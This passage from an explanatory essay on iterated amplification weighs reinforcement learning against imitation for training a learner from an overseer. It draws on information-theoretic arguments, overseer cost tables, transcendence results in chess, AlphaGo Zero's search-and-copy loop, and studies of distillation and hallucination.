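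The proof relies on the implicit score depending only on the ratio of two probabilities. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in 10^20 to one in 10^18, its score rises by log 100, or 4.6, but in practice the model will still never produce it. Razin and colleagues confirmed this by training a one-billion-parameter model in this way on Hamiltonian cycles. On new networks, it distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model, but could not generate a single correct cycle. They trace the weakness of implicit judges to a reliance on particular words. In one test, implicit judges made no mistakes on the original answers but got only about 2% right after the researchers paraphrased them, while separate reward models got all of them right.

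A separate judge may therefore be worth training because it generalises better from the same comparisons, whether or not it does so because judging is simple. This helps an overseer who has few comparisons. It is weaker evidence about RL versus imitation, because both arms of the main experiment used DPO. The experiment did not include a learner trained to imitate the best of its 25 summaries, which is the comparison Li and Liu recommend.

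### How much information is in a score?

Hubinger drew on the maxim that evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it, and inferred that approval should give a richer training signal than imitation. Measured in bits, a score is much poorer than a demonstration. If attempts pass with probability q, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This comes to 1 bit when half the attempts pass, which is the maximum, 0.47 bits when 10% pass, and 0.08 bits when 1% pass. At a 1% pass rate nearly every score is a fail, and a fail was what anyone would have predicted.

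A demonstration carries −log₂ p(y | x) bits, which is the imitation loss in base 2. A 300-word answer carries 300 bits if the learner gives each word a probability of one half. At a 1% pass rate, the learner would need about 3,700 scores to receive as many bits. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) applies this argument to programming: a failed test shows that a program is wrong but not where or why, whereas a model that imitates working programs is given the right continuation at every step.

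However, bits measure how surprising a signal is, and much of what surprises the learner may not matter. A worked solution to a mathematics problem includes one person's choice of words, notation and order, and these add to the learner's loss just as the reasoning does. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that imitation has to absorb all of it, because nothing in a demonstration marks which features made it succeed. In RL, features that affect the score correlate with it across many attempts, and the rest average out.

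They tested this by limiting how much training could change the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, solved 76% of a set of school-level word problems before this training. When training could adjust only 13 numbers, RL raised this to 91% and imitation to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and imitation 84%. Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is less information than the 300-word demonstration above carries. So this improvement needed few bits, and they were easier to learn with RL than with imitation.

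The result probably depends on how much the model had already learned. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems earlier, so RL only had to bring out an existing skill. Imitation did work well once training could change a million parameters or more. They add that imitation might give different results if the model imitated its own outputs.

The learner's own attempts are of no use without scores. The 2025 version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues proves this for a variant of SPIN, a method that treats demonstrations as preferred answers and the learner's own samples as rejected ones. On average, the variant's training step is identical to that of plain imitation, because the samples contribute a REINFORCE step in which every answer scores 1, which favours no answer over any other.

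Whether an amplified overseer's demonstrations carry much more information than its scores depends largely on where the demonstrations come from. Suppose the overseer draws 64 answers from the learner, scores them, and passes on the best as a demonstration. The learner wrote that answer, however long it is, so the overseer added only the choice of one answer out of 64, which carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If RL used scores for the same 64 answers and 1% of attempts passed, the scores would carry about 5 bits, nearly as much as the demonstration. The demonstration carries much more only when the overseer puts something into the answer that the learner would hardly ever have written, for instance by assembling it from the answers to subquestions.

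### The overseer's bill

The compute requirements work out similarly. Suppose an attempt takes one call to the learner, and judging it takes five more because the overseer asks copies of the learner to check five parts of the answer. The table compares the number of calls needed for one demonstration with the number needed for 64 scored attempts in RL.

| How the overseer makes the demonstration | Cost of judging one attempt | One demonstration | 64 scored attempts |
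|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of 64 attempts | 5 | 384 | 384 |
| Builds it with 100 calls | 5 | 100 | 384 |
| Builds it with 10,000 calls | 5 | 10,000 | 384 |
| Builds it with 100 calls, and can judge only by solving the problem again | 100 | 100 | 6,464 |

When the demonstration comes from a search, imitation needs the same 64 attempts and 64 judgements as RL, so easy judging favours neither. When the overseer builds the answer and this takes 100 units, RL takes fewer units only if it can learn as much from 16 or fewer scored attempts as imitation learns from the demonstration. If building the answer takes 10,000 units, that limit rises to over 1,600 attempts. When the overseer has to solve the problem afresh to judge each attempt, RL takes far more units than imitation. The overseer could reduce the total by solving the problem once and comparing every attempt with the solution, but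 it would then already have a demonstration.

Judging therefore saves effort only where building an answer takes much more work than checking the learner's own. Even there, imitation can get the same saving. If a fraction q of the learner's attempts succeed, an overseer goes through 1/q attempts on average to find one success, which takes (1 + 5)/q units, or 600 units when q is 1%. As in the codebreaking recipe, the overseer can then hand over that success as a demonstration, so it doesn't need to spend 10,000 units building one.

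The prices leave out two differences, one favoring imitation and the other favoring RL. A developer can train on a stored demonstration several times, while RL, as Morris and colleagues describe it, generates new attempts in every pass because the learner has changed. But RL uses all 64 scores and can make the failures less likely, while imitation keeps only the best attempt and discards the other 63.

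Search also takes far fewer tries if the overseer can judge unfinished answers. If a problem needs ten correct steps and a learner gets each next step right with probability 0.2, a complete attempt is correct about once in ten million tries. If a verifier checks each step as it appears and the learner retries that step after every rejection, the learner needs an average of five tries per step, or about 50 in all.

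In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that something similar is possible when the verifier has to learn. During training, one or more weak generators propose candidates for each step until the verifier accepts one. An expert then checks the outcome, and if the verifier accepted a bad step or got stuck because it rejected a good one, it learns from its first mistake. After training, the combined system works without the expert and returns either a full solution or "I don't know". The rate of wrong solutions depends on how often the verifier accepts bad steps, while rejecting good steps mainly leads to more unanswered questions.

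The theorem assumes that some verifier in the set under consideration agrees with the expert on every step, and that a correct step always leaves the problem solvable. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier trained only on records of a perfect expert must either reject many good steps or accept bad ones far more often than one that learns from its own mistakes. The expert never rejects a good step, so the records contain no examples of what the generator does after a wrong rejection.

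In this scheme the generator never changes, so all the improvement comes from checking and retrying. A developer could afterwards train the generator to imitate the solutions that passed. Easy and reliable judging is therefore very valuable to an amplified overseer, but it also makes demonstrations easier to produce.

Human time is a separate cost, because an hour of a person's time costs far more than a call to the learner. In an email that Dai later quoted, Saunders reported that the RL form of amplification is easier to run in experiments with human participants, partly because of the size of the tree of subquestions that people must work through to complete a task. Another reason was that experiments can use experts who know the whole tree, as in the reading-comprehension experiments at Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break up reasoning tasks. Saunders still leaned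 towards imitation where possible, but allowed that some tasks might be much easier with RL. These practical observations bear on the early stages of amplification, when people do much of the work themselves. Once a model has learned to split questions the way a person does, as in the experiments of 2018, most of the cost is computation.

### When the judge also writes the demonstrations

An amplified overseer can both demonstrate and judge, and so can a strong language model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model does both. At the time, developers often trained open models first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then to learn from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage brought large gains, which looked like evidence for learning from scores.

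Sharma and colleagues trained several open models on a fixed set of user questions. In the two-stage version, the models first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the questions, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. For most models, this raised the win rate against an older reference model by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the questions did as well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the two-stage version, the preference stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with an early version of Claude in place of GPT-4.

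The test should have favoured the preference stage, because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final win rates. The earlier gains seem to have come mostly from using a weak model to write the demonstrations and a strong one to judge.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation that has 100 answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Half a million demonstrations from the teacher produced a better student than half a million judged pairs of the student's own answers, because those pairs contained hardly any good answers to reinforce. If the student had sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, learning from judgements might have worked better.

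They also question whether judging takes less work than demonstrating for a language model. A person finds it less tiring to compare two answers than to write one, but a model has to read the question and both answers before it can choose, which may take more computation than writing a single answer.

The result may not generalise, for two reasons. First, the preference stage used offline DPO on fixed pairs, the weaker of the two methods in the summarisation experiment, so training on fresh attempts might have added more. Second, Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human teachers. People who write demonstrations in bulk may not put in enough effort, or know enough, to write a good answer, yet still prefer the better answer when they see it, like the person in the three-answer example. The same is true of an amplified overseer that answers questions hastily but judges answers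 carefully. An overseer that puts the same effort into both is more like GPT-4 when it both writes the demonstrations and judges the answers.

Later experiments on mathematical reasoning compared distillation from a strong model with RL on a weaker one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its large model R1 mainly by RL on problems with checkable answers. It then trained one copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, with large-scale RL and another only to imitate R1's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the RL copy solved 47.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the distilled copy solved 72.6%. The distilled copy also scored 3 to 23 points higher on every other measure.

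The distilled models in the Qwen2.5 family learned from about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), but far fewer can be enough. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), the same 32-billion-parameter base model was trained to imitate R1's solutions to 920 past competition problems, and this also beat applying RL directly to the base model.

In these comparisons, imitation had the advantage of a stronger teacher, R1, which got its skill from RL. A full comparison would also count what it took to train R1, although one R1 can teach many students. The DeepSeek researchers conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL. An amplified overseer consists of copies of the student working together, with no outside source of skill like R1's separate training.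 The R1 results therefore apply to it only to the extent that the copies together outperform a single copy by as much as R1 outperformed its students.

RL can also improve a model that has already learned from a good demonstrator. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) reports that RL further raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, to 39.33% on AIME 2024. Sharma and colleagues had found almost no gain from a second training stage, but their judge was the model that wrote the demonstrations. In competition mathematics, the final answer is scored against a known result, so RL can correct a student even where its teacher was wrong.

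## Can a model trained on demonstrations outperform its demonstrator?

The third usual reason for choosing RL is that a model that copies its demonstrator can't outperform it. On a question x, a learner's average score is the sum of p(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible answers y, where p(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y and r(x, y) is that answer's score. A learner that gives every answer with exactly the demonstrator's probability therefore gets the same average score. More demonstrations make the copy more exact, but they don't change the score it converges to.

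If several demonstrators answer equally often, a perfect copy reproduces the average of their probabilities. Its score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for demonstrators who all face the same mix of questions. The proof assumes that the copy is exact, the demonstrators stay the same, and the learner samples its answers from the probabilities it has learned. If any of these assumptions fails, the learner may do better than its demonstrators, sometimes without any reward.

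### Averaging out errors

The easiest condition to change is the last one. Developers can set the temperature, τ, at which a model produces answers. The model raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as τ approaches zero the model gives its most likely answer every time.

The three answers from the first section, A, B and C, score 0, 0.6 and 1. If the demonstrator now gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the demonstrator and a perfect copy both average 0.68. Sampling the copy at τ = 0.5 changes its probabilities to 0.11, 0.24 and 0.66 and raises its average score to 0.80. As τ approaches 0, the copy almost always answers C and its average score approaches 1. Lowering the temperature helps here because the demonstrator's most common answer is also the best one. It would not help a copy of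 the original demonstrator, who always gave B.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained separate models on Lichess, a chess site, using human games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of the game. The training data did not include board positions, rules or player ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

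At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They beat the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed 1500 at any temperature.

A weak player often plays sensibly for many moves and then blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one in each position, so sampling at a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players. The gains were uneven, as we would expect if this explanation is right. In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's winning chances by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

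Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They found less variety of moves in the stronger players' games, which supports this, although they could measure variety only in positions that many games share. They also say that the method removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

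A model trained on demonstrations from many people can outperform each of them if they make different errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent random errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the right answer could be the most common one even if few experts gave it. Real people often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer is wrong.

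Even so, a model can outperform its demonstrators if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote 90% of the training text in their own field and 10% in the other's, a model that copies the mixture exactly is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time, without changing the temperature. The ceiling proof doesn't cover this case because the two demonstrators answer different questions. In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, models came close to perfect accuracy with experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their own areas.

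A model trained on demonstrations from several experts has more difficulty with questions that no single expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that required one fact from each of two experts, such as the birthplace of a company's founder when one expert knows the founder and another knows the birthplace. A one-billion-parameter model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, so that each step was a question some expert could have answered, it got over 60%.

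### Choosing the better demonstrations

A model can also outperform its demonstrator if training discards the poor demonstrations or gives more weight to the good ones. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes both as ways of doing RL by supervised learning. Both require someone to score the demonstrations, even if only as good or poor.

If training weights each demonstration by its score, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly gives each answer a probability proportional to the demonstrator's probability times the score. For the demonstrator with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the model's probabilities are 0, 0.26 and 0.74, and the average score rises from 0.68 to 0.89. In general, if the demonstrator's scores have mean m and variance v, the model's average score is m + v/m. If the demonstrator's answers all score the same, v is zero and weighting doesn't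 help.

This kind of imitation is closely related to RL. Write d(y) for the demonstrator's probabilities and p(y) for the learner's, and assume that no score is negative. The learner's average score is then

Σ d(y) × [p(y)/d(y)] × r(y) ≥ Σ d(y) × r(y) × [1 + log(p(y)/d(y))]

because u is never less than 1 + log u. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on the learner is Σ d(y) r(y) log p(y), which is the imitation objective with each demonstration weighted by its score. So weighted imitation raises a floor under the score that RL tries to maximise. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about filtering, where every score is 0 or 1.

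*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) points out that the floor equals the true average only while the learner matches the demonstrator. The further the learner moves from the demonstrator, the less informative the floor is about its actual score. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training only on successes keeps the learner close to the source of its data, which limits progress until it produces new samples.

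Filtering can still be very useful with a fixed set of demonstrations. *TOPReward* (2026) reports an experiment on six real robot tasks with 50 demonstrations each, some of them clumsy. Training gave more weight to the parts of a demonstration where a computed score showed progress. On all six tasks, these robots completed more of the subtasks than robots trained by plain imitation. The training did not use RL, but the improvement came from the score.

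### A demonstrator that improves

In iterated amplification, the overseer improves along with the learner, so the ceiling rises each round. A simple version uses three copies of the learner and a majority vote. Suppose that every question is a yes-or-no question and that each copy is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three copies are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

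p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three demonstrators are each right with probability p = 0.7 and err independently, their majority vote is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. If a learner copies this vote perfectly, a vote among three copies of the learner is right 88% of the time, provided their errors are also independent, and another round gives 96%. Nobody marks answers as correct or scores them at any stage.

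The table compares this climb with two less favorable cases. In the middle column, all copies share the same misconception on a fifth of the questions. On the rest, each copy is right 87.5% of the time, so overall accuracy again starts at 70%.

| | Independent errors, from 70% | Shared error on a fifth of questions | Independent errors, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 40% |
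| After round 1 | 78% | 77% | 35% |
| After round 2 | 88% | 80% | 28% |
| After round 3 | 96% | 80% | 20% |

Voting corrects errors that differ between copies but not errors they share, so the middle column stops at 80%. A learner that starts at 40% gets worse, because two wrong copies outvote one right copy more often than the reverse. Voting can also hurt a learner with a high average. A learner that is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half averages 70%, but the first vote lowers this to about 68%.

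In practice, the copies are likely to share errors, since they are the same model with the same training. If the model gives the same answer to a question every time, three copies are no better than one.

Voting also can't produce a better answer than the learner's own most common one. Repeated rounds of training make that answer more likely, but sampling at a temperature near zero does the same without training. The best-of-three recipe for codebreaking could improve on the most common answer because the overseer judged the candidates instead of counting them.

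A person can also get more out of the copies by asking them different questions. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives the example of a system that can't say whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. When asked how much of each dissolves in a litre, it answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person compares the two figures and concludes that sugar is more soluble. If the learner then trains on many such answers, it may learn to answer questions like the original one directly.

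Christiano calls a level of skill reachable if a chain of learners leads up to it, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction is a dividing line that no learner below it can cross, even when amplified. One possible obstruction is a task that depends on an idea too large for any single helper. Christiano imagines a textbook on general relativity written by many copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for one day. No copy has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group, and Christiano doesn't know how to arrange that.

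### What the 2018 experiments tested

The five algorithmic tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 avoid this obstruction because each can be split up in a known way. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the learner must find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The hand-written program that stood in for the person splits 20 applications, for example, into two lots of ten. It queries one copy of the learner for the item's position after the first ten, then queries another copy for where that item goes after ten more. For a single application, it looks up the true answer.

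On each task, the program answered between 6,000 and 24,000 requests for help splitting questions and combining answers, but it never supplied the solution to a large problem.

The learner trained on small problems first, starting at size 8 and moving to larger ones whenever it could predict at least 85% of its training answers. Christiano and colleagues found that the learner was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, as the ceiling argument suggests. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of problem than the learner was on the level below, because one answer requires several correct subanswers. If two subanswers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 98% of the time. In these experiments, the losses were small enough that the learner still mastered the tasks.

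The route-finding task also contained a small search. To choose the first step towards a destination, the program took one candidate from a copy of the learner. The second candidate was either another copy's output or a random neighbouring point. If both were possible steps, the program compared their distances to the destination and kept the closer one.

Experiments with language models have used a similar loop that replaces the decomposition with a check on the results. This is filtered imitation, with the model as its own demonstrator. In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the attempts that reached the correct answer. ReST-EM (2024) does much the same for mathematics and programming.

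Ng and Dodgson (2026) show in *Success Can Still Fail* that the loop can break down even when every demonstration is a verified success. A seven-billion-parameter model had to free disk space by deleting disposable files without touching protected ones or damaging the system, and a program kept the successful attempts. The researchers started each round from the original model and trained it on up to three recent collections of successes, plus 500 fixed examples. They ran the process from three different starting collections.

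With ordinary imitation, success had fallen to 3.2% by the sixth round, and all three runs ended by the eighth because the model produced too few successes to train on. A modified form of imitation multiplied the loss on each word by the probability the model currently gave that word, and added a penalty for moving away from the original model. It completed all ten rounds and reached 92.3% success. By the sixth round, success was 3.0% with the penalty alone and 22.2% with the weighting alone.

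When Ng and Dodgson trained with both changes on the data from the weighting-only runs, success rose from 22.2% to 66.8%, so the demonstrations were not the main problem. The weighting changes the step for each word from ∇log p to ∇p, the same form that Saunders used for the best answer X*. This reduces the influence of words to which the model assigns low probability.

This experiment covers one task and one model, and it doesn't test amplification, since nobody split the task up and a program could check the result. It does show that better answers from the overseer don't always produce a better next learner.

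### Go programs that copy their own search

DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero combine imitation with RL in two different ways. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo by imitation first and then by RL. They trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and REINFORCE made the moves from won games more likely. The RL network beat the imitation network in over 80% of their games.

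This fits the usual picture of RL surpassing a human demonstrator. However, the complete program also searched through possible moves, and the weaker imitation network guided that search better than the RL network did. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best move. The RL network was more useful for training a third network, which estimated who would win from a given position.

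Expert iteration puts the search inside the training loop. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applies this method to the board game Hex, calling the search the expert and the network that copies it the apprentice. The expert played out 10,000 simulated continuations before each move. After training on the expert's choices, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it, so the apprentice played about as well without looking ahead.

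They then used the apprentice to steer the search towards promising moves. The steered search won 97% of games against the original one. Doubling the number of simulations instead would have given a 56% win rate. Copying had only brought the apprentice level with its expert, and the large gain came from using the apprentice to build a better expert. In each round, the expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much the next apprentice can improve by copying.

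AlphaGo Zero used the same loop for Go, starting from random play and without human games. In each position, the search ran 1,600 simulations and gave each move a probability π according to how often it had explored that move. The network produced its own move probabilities p and an estimate v of the game's result. When the game ended, the winner z was recorded as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to reduce

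loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large parameters

The middle term is the imitation loss from the first section, with the search as the demonstrator and no score weighting the loss. The reward enters through the first term, which trains the network to predict who wins. The search uses these predictions to decide which moves to explore, so the results of past games help determine which moves the network copies next.

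After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

A larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four, so the search still played far better than the network trained to copy it.

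### What replaces the winner of the game?

If Go had no winner, AlphaGo Zero could still search, and its network could still copy the search. But there would be no outcome to check the predictions that guide the search against, so the search and the network could settle on any self-consistent style of play. The same thing happens on a small scale with the majority vote that starts at 40%, where the copies agree more and more but are wrong more often.

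Iterated amplification uses no external reward, so the goal is implicit in how the person splits up questions and combines the answers. In the 2018 experiments, correct answers depended on the program's rules and the facts it looked up, but on a real task they would have to depend on the person's judgement at each step.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person could ask copies of the learner about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, and each of those questions can be split further. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh construction costs now against better service later, and the learner is meant to learn these along with the factual skills. If the person always forgets maintenance costs, the learner will learn to leave them out too, and there is no defeat to reveal the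 mistake, as there could be in a game. The city could measure how the system performs, but only after a delay that Christiano and colleagues put at ten years.

If a demonstrator forgets maintenance, switching to RL wouldn't fix the problem if the same person provided the scores, because they would forget maintenance when scoring too. RL avoids this problem when the scores come from another source, such as the result of a game or the measured performance of a transit system. Imitation can also use those results, either to filter the demonstrations or, as in AlphaGo Zero, to guide the search that the learner copies.

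## What if the learner cannot copy the overseer exactly?

Christiano wants RL in iterated amplification mainly because the learner will eventually be unable to reproduce the overseer's answers. Each round gives the overseer better helpers, but the learner has a fixed number of parameters and must answer alone. When the answers become too hard to reproduce, imitation will produce only an approximation, and Christiano worries that an approximation of a good action may not be a good action. For example, a robot that almost copies the movements for picking up a glass may knock it over.

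### The closest copy of a block-stacker

In *Against mimicry*, a post on the AI alignment website Arbital, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses after the second block in the rest. The robot cannot move that fast. It can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

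One way to measure how closely the robot copies the person is the KL divergence with the robot as P and the person as Q. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does, the divergence is infinite. Minimizing this divergence therefore produces a robot that always fails, even though the person succeeds 95% of the time.

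If we reverse the order and make the person P, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person often stacks quickly and the robot never does. Ordinary imitation uses this order, but a trained model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the robot's model gives quick stacking a probability of one in a million. The divergence is then finite, and the table compares three ways of dividing the remaining probability. A judge scores stacked blocks at 1 and a collapsed pile at 0.

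| Robot's behaviour | Divergence, robot as P | Divergence, person as P | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 3.0 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Fails half the time, otherwise stacks slowly | Infinite | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Stacks slowly, fails once in a million | Infinite | 13.6 | 1 |

Both orders favour failing, because the robot can match only the failed demonstrations. RL with the judge's scores favours slow stacking, provided the robot sometimes manages it during training.

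A few slow demonstrations would hardly help. If the person stacked slowly in 0.1% of trials and failed in 5%, the robot's closest copy would keep that 1:50 ratio of slow successes to failures and succeed about 2% of the time. Removing the failures from the demonstrations doesn't help either, since it leaves only quick stacking, which the robot can't do.

Imitation works if the demonstrations are the robot's own successful but slow attempts. The best-of-three recipe is similar, since copies of the learner write most of the candidates. Christiano's problem arises when the overseer constructs an answer the learner would not have produced.

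In the comments on the post, one commenter asked whether the robot's limitation was physical. Another replied that a learner can also fall short because it has too few parameters or too little data, or because training gets stuck. Christiano said the post was mostly about imitating an amplified overseer, which he expected the learner would never have enough capacity to copy exactly.

### Writing an expert's answer one word at a time

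Christiano also argued that copying an expert exactly is usually much harder than doing the expert's task. A language model that writes word by word has to work out how the expert would continue from each point, and that can be harder than writing a complete answer of its own.

Suppose the task is to write a forty-digit number, followed by two twenty-digit numbers that multiply to give it. The expert picks two numbers at random, multiplies them, and writes the product first. A learner trained to copy the expert has to predict the factors from the product, which means factoring a forty-digit number. If it can't, training teaches it to write plausible twenty-digit numbers that are almost always wrong.

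In RL, the learner can choose its own product. For example, it could write 1 followed by 39 zeros, then give the factors as 5 followed by 19 zeros and 2 followed by 19 zeros. The judge only has to multiply the factors to check the answer. The expert could also make imitation easier by writing the factors first, so the learner would have to learn multiplication instead of factoring.

A milder version of this argument concerns wording. Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing, notes that imitation penalises a learner for giving an equally good answer in different words, even if the demonstrator's wording is harder for it to learn. Goldberg doesn't find this a convincing case for RL, because imitating human-written answers works well in practice.

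### Copying a teacher who knows more

Goldberg gives more weight to an argument about knowledge, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose a demonstration answers a factual question. If the learner already knows the answer, training teaches it to use what it knows. If it doesn't, training still makes it more likely to give that answer. The learner may only memorise the answer, which does little harm. But if it generalises, it learns to answer other questions confidently when it doesn't know the answers.

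The demonstrator can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the learner knows. Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require RL, in which invented answers score badly because they are usually wrong. The overseer can also score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the learner has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. But RL can't reward "I don't know" if the learner never says it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase by imitation first.

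In a direct test, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on written answers and varied the share of factual claims in them that the model already knew. They asked the model five questions about each claim, twice each, and counted the claim as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. Every version of the training data had the same prompts and number of refusals. The trained models then wrote biographies of 500 people.

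| Share of factual claims in training that the model knew | Biography claims that Wikipedia supports | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The percentages exclude refusals, so the model trained only on known claims was also more accurate when it answered. The training answers differed in length, though, averaging 16.5 claims in the top row and 12.6 in the bottom row.

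These results support Goldberg's diagnosis but not his conclusion that RL is necessary. In their main comparison, Becker and colleagues rewrote the demonstrations to remove claims the model hadn't already learned, and the share of biography claims that were supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2% by imitation alone. But refusals also rose, from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell by about half. An amplified overseer could test its demonstrations in a similar way by querying a copy of the learner to find out what it has already learned.

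Other experiments suggest that false answers after imitation have more than one cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it could already state correctly and 8,000 that were new to it. Its accuracy on other facts it could state correctly before training fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they left out the new facts, accuracy held steady.

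Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about invented places. Learning 10,000 facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", lowered accuracy on known facts by 10.3 points, but the drop was only 2.1 points when the names were random codes. If the model had merely learned a habit of guessing, both sets should have done similar damage. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts the model already stores. They also reduced the original 15-point loss to about 2 points without RL, by penalising changes from an earlier copy of the model. But their test measures how many known answers the model loses, while Goldberg's argument also covers questions the model could never answer.

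### How much does a large gap hurt?

Distillation experiments show that a small model can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one. *Distillation Scaling Laws (2025)* gives a formula for predicting a student's performance. An unlimited student could match any teacher, but a limited student eventually gets worse as its teacher becomes more capable. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners (2025)* compared small and large teachers from several model families and reported that the stronger teacher did not always produce the better student.

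*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated some of these experiments and also tested the students before distillation. On five sets of mathematics problems, copying a teacher's written reasoning made most students worse. The earlier experiments had therefore often compared two students that both performed worse than before distillation.

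The earlier experiments also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed some of the stronger teacher's advantage. Kajitsuka and colleagues used all of each teacher's correct solutions and chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those 11, the smallest students tended to do better with the smaller teacher. But when the teachers differed greatly in accuracy, students of the more accurate teacher did as well or better.

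Most of these results come from single runs with small test sets, and the students learned from outside teachers rather than from copies of themselves. The results suggest that copying a teacher imperfectly can be worse than not copying it at all, as Christiano feared, but that learning from a strong teacher often helps even when the student cannot copy it exactly.

### An overseer who simplifies

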